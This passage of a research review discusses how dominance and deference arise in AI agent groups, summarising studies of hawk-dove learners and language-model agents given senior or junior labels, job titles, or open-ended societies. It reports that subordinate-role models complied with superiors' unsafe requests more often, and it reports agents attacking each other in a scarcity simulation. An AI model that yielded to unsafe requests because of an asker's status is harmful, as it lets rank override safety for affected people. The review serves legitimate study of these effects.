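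A direct test could start with settled Chicken Coop groups. Researchers would gradually reduce one subordinate's loss from a clash to less than 2, where a challenge becomes worthwhile, without changing its network or anyone else's payoffs. They would record how many generations pass before it challenges, how many clashes follow, and whether other pairs also reverse.

The researchers would then restore the original payoffs. Under these payoffs, the new order should last, because the formerly dominant agent has learned to yield and the new dominant agent still earns 5 by playing hawk against it. If current strength determines rank, the new order should instead break down. The researchers could repeat the test with a higher learning rate, or with Advantage Alignment added to the subordinate's training, to see whether faster learning or greater foresight can also overturn an established rank.

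Replacing the subordinate with a stronger agent requires an extra control, because a newcomer with an untrained network would also behave differently, and its random early moves alone might cause a reversal. Researchers could give one newcomer the added strength and a copy of the old network, and another an untrained network with no added strength. If only the stronger copy rose in rank, greater capability would be the likely cause.

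## Rank and deference among language-model agents

The agents in Chicken Coop learned to yield from reward alone, whereas a language model is trained on text that includes many scenes of junior people deferring to senior ones. A language-model agent that defers to a superior may be repeating that pattern, even if it would face no penalty for refusing.

The computer scientist Anvesh Rao Vijjini attributes such behaviour to imitation, saying in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that models "are simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation". Instruction-following is another possibility, because developers train these models to do what a prompt asks. An agent prompted to trust a senior colleague may comply just as it would with a request to write in French.

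Whether a hierarchy stays stable depends partly on why its agents yield. An agent that yields to a rival because it has lost their past fights should stop yielding when it starts to win, but one that yields because its prompt calls it a trainee may go on yielding however capable it becomes. A new prompt could also reverse the ranks at once. In the experiments below, the models' weights stay fixed while the agents interact, so a win or a loss can affect a later meeting only if the agent's prompt or saved notes mention it.

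Researchers use words like "status" and "authority" for several behaviours in these experiments. An agent may adopt another's judgement, which is closer to prestige than to dominance if nobody threatens it. It may give more attention to a popular agent. Or it may give up a resource because its rival would otherwise attack, as in the hawk-dove game. Most experiments with language models have measured one of the first two behaviours.

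### Senior and junior copies of one model

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) adapted a 1972 experiment by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues. Berger's team led enlisted members of the US Air Force to believe that their partner held a different rank, then asked each pair to judge whether a pattern contained more black or more white. Rank affected how readily people changed their answer after seeing their partner's, although rank has nothing to do with eyesight.

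In Barkett's version, two language models read the same film review and rated it from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each then read a description of its partner, saw both ratings and could revise its own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating by more than 0.01 towards its partner's first rating.

| First and second model | Labels | First model defers | Second model defers |
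|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy | Senior and junior | 24% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior and junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior and senior | 77% | 74% |

Barkett found a gap of 35 percentage points between two labeled copies of the same model. The copies did not differ in ability, so the labels must have caused the gap. Barkett's method section reports 50 trials per condition and the results table about 500, but a gap this large would be clear with either number.

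In the prompts, however, Barkett explicitly called one copy the "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and stated whose judgement took precedence. In a pilot study, Barkett had described only the partners' credentials and experience, and the gap was 6 points, which chance could explain. Barkett concludes that the models respond mainly to explicit instructions about authority, and much less to the kind of social cue that sways people.

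Each pair met only once. A longer experiment could show whether the junior copy would go on deferring to a senior copy that kept making obvious mistakes.

### Why two unequal models both deferred

Under equal labels, GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 78% of trials and GPT-4.1-nano in 76%. When GPT-4.1-nano had the senior label, it deferred in only 37% of trials, while GPT-3.5-turbo deferred as often as under equal labels. Barkett treats GPT-3.5-turbo as the less capable model and concludes that differences in capability outweigh status, but the large gap between the models appeared only when GPT-4.1-nano had the senior label.

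When the labels contradicted capability, the stronger model deferred in 77% of trials and the weaker one in 74%. The order did not reverse, since the stronger model would then have deferred much more often than the weaker one. The two rates add up to 151%, so both models must have moved towards each other in at least 51% of trials. If one model rates a review at 0.6 and the other at 0.8, and both change to 0.7, Barkett's measure counts two acts of deference, although the models have only met halfway.

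Barkett suggests that the models detect which of them is more capable and that labels cannot override this. That seems unlikely, because the prompts did not name the partner's model and each agent saw only one number from its partner. More simply, GPT-3.5-turbo may have ignored the labels, since the table shows that it deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its label. Even without a junior label, GPT-4.1-nano deferred to GPT-3.5-turbo in about 76% of trials, which left little room for the label to increase its deference. Pairing two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo as senior and junior would test whether it ignores the labels.

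Unequal models may also have had more chances to defer. Two agents cannot move towards each other if they start with the same rating, and copies of one model probably agree more often than different models do. Suppose the copies gave the same first rating in 43% of trials, the unequal models never did, and every model deferred in 76% of its disagreements. The copies would then defer in 43% of all trials, which is about what Barkett found. Counting only the trials with different first ratings would show how much of the apparent effect of capability remains.

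Both models are also old. The GPT-3.5-turbo version dates from November 2023 and the GPT-4.1-nano version from April 2025. Newer models are far more capable and might give more weight to whether a partner's rating fits the review.

### Bosses and subordinates in conversation

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested six models in 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous-chef. Human judges perceived 96.5% of the pairs as unequal in status. The prompts were therefore designed to suggest hierarchy, but unlike Barkett's, they relied on familiar job titles.

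In one experiment, an agent tried to change its partner's mind, starting from arguments in an existing set of persuasive dialogues. In another, an agent asked its partner for something the partner should have refused to provide, such as a dirty joke. A separate model, GPT-5, judged whether each attempt succeeded. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Subordinate persuades superior | Superior persuades subordinate | Superior meets subordinate's unsafe request | Subordinate meets superior's unsafe request |
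|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 26.6 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0 | 30.9 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3 | 24.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9 | 18.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 6.1 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

Higher status raised an agent's persuasiveness by 1.6 to 6.4 points and others' compliance with its unsafe requests by 2.0 to 3.7 points. The differences were small but went in the same direction in all six models. Subordinates met unsafe requests 29% to 61% more often than superiors did, but still refused their superiors in at least 88% of cases.

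The persuasion gap narrowed slightly as conversations went on, falling for Qwen from 5.9 points after five turns to 5.1 after 15. It was also smaller for larger models, at 1.6 points for the larger Llama and 6.1 for the smaller one. The evidence on compliance is less clear, because the paper gives two different figures for the larger Llama and one of them shows no drop.

Superiors may have succeeded more often for reasons other than subordinates' deference to rank. A model playing a principal may argue more confidently than one playing a teacher, and confident arguments might persuade listeners of any rank. Researchers could separate these effects by showing a listener the same argument under different job titles. The judge is also a weak point, since it agreed with human annotators in only about 80% of cases and may have been biased toward naming the superior as the winner.

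The agents' speech is better evidence of imitation. In human groups, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than the others. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with words like "we" making up 3.7% of a superior's speech and 2.9% of a subordinate's. The choice of pronoun gave the agents no obvious advantage in their task, so the most natural explanation is that they were copying human speech. The imitation was inconsistent, though. Two of the six models did not show the pronoun pattern, and subordinates did not match their partner's wording significantly more than superiors did.

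Vijjini and colleagues attribute the effects on persuasion and compliance mainly to the conversation itself and to pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They found that models trained on example answers behaved much like models also trained on people's preferences, which makes preference training an unlikely source. But both kinds of model had learned from example answers, so the effects could come from those answers rather than from pretraining. Testing a model after pretraining alone would help to decide between these explanations.

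Instructions could reduce the gaps, at least in GPT-5, but they seem to have done so mainly by making agents harder for anyone to persuade. When the prompt asked that status have no effect, subordinates persuaded superiors in 1.6% of conversations and superiors persuaded subordinates in 1.8%. In relative terms, superiors were still about 13% more successful than subordinates, compared with 16% without the instruction, so agents seem to have remained almost as sensitive to rank.

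### Three societies without assigned ranks

Language-model agents can end up with unequal influence even when nobody assigns them ranks. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a rural community that shares what it produces. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) studied models that answer questions together. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave their agents no task.

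| | Ji and colleagues | Zhang and Krishnamurthy | Alisch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | DeepSeek-V3 | Pairs of GPT, Gemini or Llama models | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
| Agents | 18 | 4 at the start, with more joining during the run | 50 |
| Length | 30 rounds | 100 steps | Ten runs, about 700 hours in total |
| Closest measure to rank | How closely others' work matches an agent's proposals | Communication sent divided by communication received | None |
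| What lasted | An unequal spread of authority | A gap between two types of agent | Some pairs that kept talking |

### Authority and proposals in a simulated village

Ji and colleagues put twelve of their eighteen agents in two families of six and gave the rest no family ties. In each round, agents made speeches and proposed how they and others should divide their time among three products. Each agent then decided how to divide its own time, and the community shared the results. An agent's authority was close to 1 if the others' decisions closely matched its proposals for them, and close to 0 if they did not.

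Agents that made more proposals had much more authority. More elaborate speeches and greater past earnings made no clear difference. The link between proposals and authority follows partly from how authority is defined, because an agent that proposes nothing to others scores zero.

A match between a proposal and a decision also doesn't show that one agent followed another. The agents soon specialised, which made their choices easy to predict. If B is good at one product and would have made it anyway, A still gains authority by proposing it. The researchers could check this by having each agent record its plan before it hears any proposals, then counting only changes towards a proposal.

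The prompts did not designate a leader, but they introduced the idea of rank by having each agent rate, in every round, how much respect others' actions conveyed and whether those actions were attempts "to command, negotiate, or submit". When Ji and colleagues removed the agents' components for these perceptions, for moral judgement and for social identity, average authority fell by 70% with DeepSeek-V3 and by 39% with a Gemini model, but agents still specialised about as strongly as before.

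Ji and colleagues conclude that the social structure comes from the design of their agents, not from general habits of language models. The experiment supports this, but the design includes the questions about respect and command, which may have led the agents to respond in terms of rank. A version that kept the same steps but asked only about reliability would test that. The paper's three models also provide less independent evidence than they appear to, because the main comparison has the same numbers for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on several measures, which looks like a copying error.

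Authority was still unevenly distributed after 30 rounds. Ji and colleagues describe this as persistent stratification, but their evidence is the spread of scores across the group, which would stay the same even if two agents swapped places in every round. The group would then be stable in its overall pattern, as Chase's hens were, while individual ranks kept changing.

Family had a clearer effect on cooperation than on authority. Only 6.9% of proposals went from one family to the other, less than a third of the share expected if agents had chosen at random. It is uncertain whether family ties also gave agents authority, because one of the paper's analyses found a strong combined effect of family and social identity and another found none.

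### Popularity among collaborating models

In Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks, one agent sends another a message, and the receiver decides how many words, how many further rounds and how much reasoning to devote to it. Each network contains two types of agent. A type's influence is the total communication it sends divided by the total it receives. If one type sends 60 units and receives 40, its influence is 1.5 and the other type's is 0.67.

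The stronger model usually had more influence, for example when GPT-4.1 worked with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, but role prompts could reverse this. Agents prompted to be "explainers" had more influence than "verifiers", even when the verifiers ran on a stronger Gemini model. The paper calls this a glass ceiling. But explainers have more reason to send information, and verifiers have more reason to receive and check it, so the difference in influence may mostly reflect their different tasks.

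The procedure for arranging contacts also creates some of the inequality, because it selects a type more often if that type has already accounted for more of the communication. A type that has received 80% of past communication will be the receiver in roughly 80% of new contacts, even if it makes up only half the network. Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge this and compare it to the limited view that any member of a large network has. The agents still decide how much attention to give, but only to the agents they meet.

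The paper proves that each type's share of communication settles at one long-run value. The proof assumes the average dynamics have only one stable end point. The hawk-dove game has two, because either animal can be dominant, so the proof doesn't apply to dominance orders of that kind.

Popularity can still affect a group's work, and a popular agent may lead others into error without threatening anyone. Zhang and Krishnamurthy froze finished networks and let the agents exchange information for five more rounds. Whether correct or false answers spread depended on whether the central agents were reliable. When the explainers' prominence did not reflect ability, reducing their advantage made answers modestly more accurate.

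### Fifty agents with nothing to do

Alisch and colleagues gave their agents the fewest cues about hierarchy. No prompt gave an agent a goal or a role in the group. Each agent had a fixed persona and a memory that it wrote itself, and it could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats.

In the first hours, almost every agent was in contact with others, and the agents approached a wide range of partners. Most pairs that talked soon stopped, and a silent pair had only a 1.4% chance of resuming contact in any given hour. A few pairs stayed in touch for at least seven hours in a row, which the researchers counted as a sustained relationship. Such a pair had an 81% chance of still being in contact an hour later. If that chance stayed constant, the pair would keep talking for about five more hours on average.

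The researchers ran the same world ten times from identical starting conditions, much as Chase and colleagues separated and reunited their cichlids. Pairs that formed in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as the agents' general sociability would predict. The researchers detected this only with the main combination of model and personas, not with the others they tried.

Personality hardly predicted which pairs would last. Similar and unusually strong emotions or traits, expressed by both agents during their first two hours of contact, were a better predictor. In earlier studies, agents that chose partners from a list of descriptions strongly preferred partners like themselves. Alisch and colleagues suggest that the list caused this preference because it gave the agents little else to base a choice on. The same caution applies to rank, since an agent that sees only a job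 title has little else to respond to.

Two agents can talk every hour without either giving way, so regular contact alone doesn't establish dominance. The repeated runs would suit a study of rank well, though. Researchers could give the agents something to disagree about, record which one backs down, and see whether the same agent does so in each run.

Memory might help preserve a hierarchy. When Alisch and colleagues swapped memories between an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona and each of twenty others, the recipients' answers on personality tests moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's. An agent whose notes record that it always gives way to another agent might therefore stay subordinate even after an operator replaces its underlying model with a stronger one, though nobody appears to have tested this.

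Some evidence comes from live networks, where different people run the agents. Alisch and colleagues cite research on such platforms, including Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That research found that contact was more concentrated among a small set of agents than is usual in human networks. This concentration again reflects popularity, and it could arise even if no agent ever yielded to another. The people who set up the agents may also have instructed some of them to be more active or to seek more attention.

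### Attacks, scarcity and a common ruler

*Artificial Leviathan* (2024) was an early simulation with more open conflict. It is named after a book by Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people escape a war of all against all by agreeing to obey a common ruler. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that the agents at first competed as if one could gain only at another's expense, then gradually learned to cooperate and formed a social contract.

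Obeying a common ruler would differ from a pecking order, since agents that all yield to one ruler need not yield to each other. Imitation is also hard to rule out, because the models' training text almost certainly included discussions of Hobbes. The agents may partly have reproduced his account of people submitting to a ruler.

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, tested how scarcity affects conflict. Sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved around a grid where they could gather food, trade, rest, train or attack. Each agent's strength score determined how much damage its attacks did. Pasichnyk varied how much food an agent used per turn and kept the supply constant.

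| Food used per turn | Attacks | Turns played | Attacks per turn | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 76 | 60 | 1.27 | 11 |
| 2 (second run) | 85 | 60 | 1.42 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 60 | 1.05 | 12 |
| 5 | 61 | 60 | 1.02 | 29 |
| 6 | 39 | 58 | 0.67 | 16 |
| 7 | 19 | 20 | 0.95 | 8 |

Agents attacked each other at every level of scarcity, but scarcity did not make them attack more. One reason is that they died sooner, which left fewer agents to fight. Attacks also made up a slightly smaller share of all actions in the harshest setting (about 9%) than in the mildest (at least 12%). In DeepMind's Gathering game, by contrast, learning agents fired more often when apples were scarce. Pasichnyk mentions an earlier study in a similar simulated world where GPT-4o and Gemini agents attacked at rates above 80% under scarcity, so the result may depend heavily on the model or the rules.

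Most levels had only one run, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Pasichnyk's main finding, the peak of 29 trades, also comes from a single run.

In another version, agents could reproduce, and half of them chose among proposals from the other half. Food use was again 2 per turn, yet nobody attacked in 40 turns. Twelve of the 19 agents that ever lived survived, compared with three or four of 16 in the ordinary version. This suggests that attacks, more than hunger, killed many agents when food use was low. Pasichnyk thinks the agents avoided harming potential mates. But the grid, available actions and game length had also changed, and a prompt about courtship may evoke a different kind of story than a prompt about survival does.

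Pasichnyk gave the agents no advice on strategy and did not mention rank in the prompts. But the prompts offered an action called "attack", and that word alone may suggest to agents that they are meant to fight. Researchers could test this by giving the action a neutral name and keeping its effects the same. If agents then used it much less, the name would have mattered more than the consequences.

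The study counted attacks but did not record whether particular agents learned to give way to particular rivals, so it can't show whether a dominance hierarchy formed. Researchers could use the same environment to test this and to see whether ranks follow strength. Once some agents regularly retreated from others, they could raise a subordinate's strength score without changing its notes or the rest of its prompt. If the subordinate soon challenged its superior, it would be responding to its chances of winning. If it kept retreating until researchers deleted its notes about past defeats, the hierarchy would depend more on those notes than on current strength.
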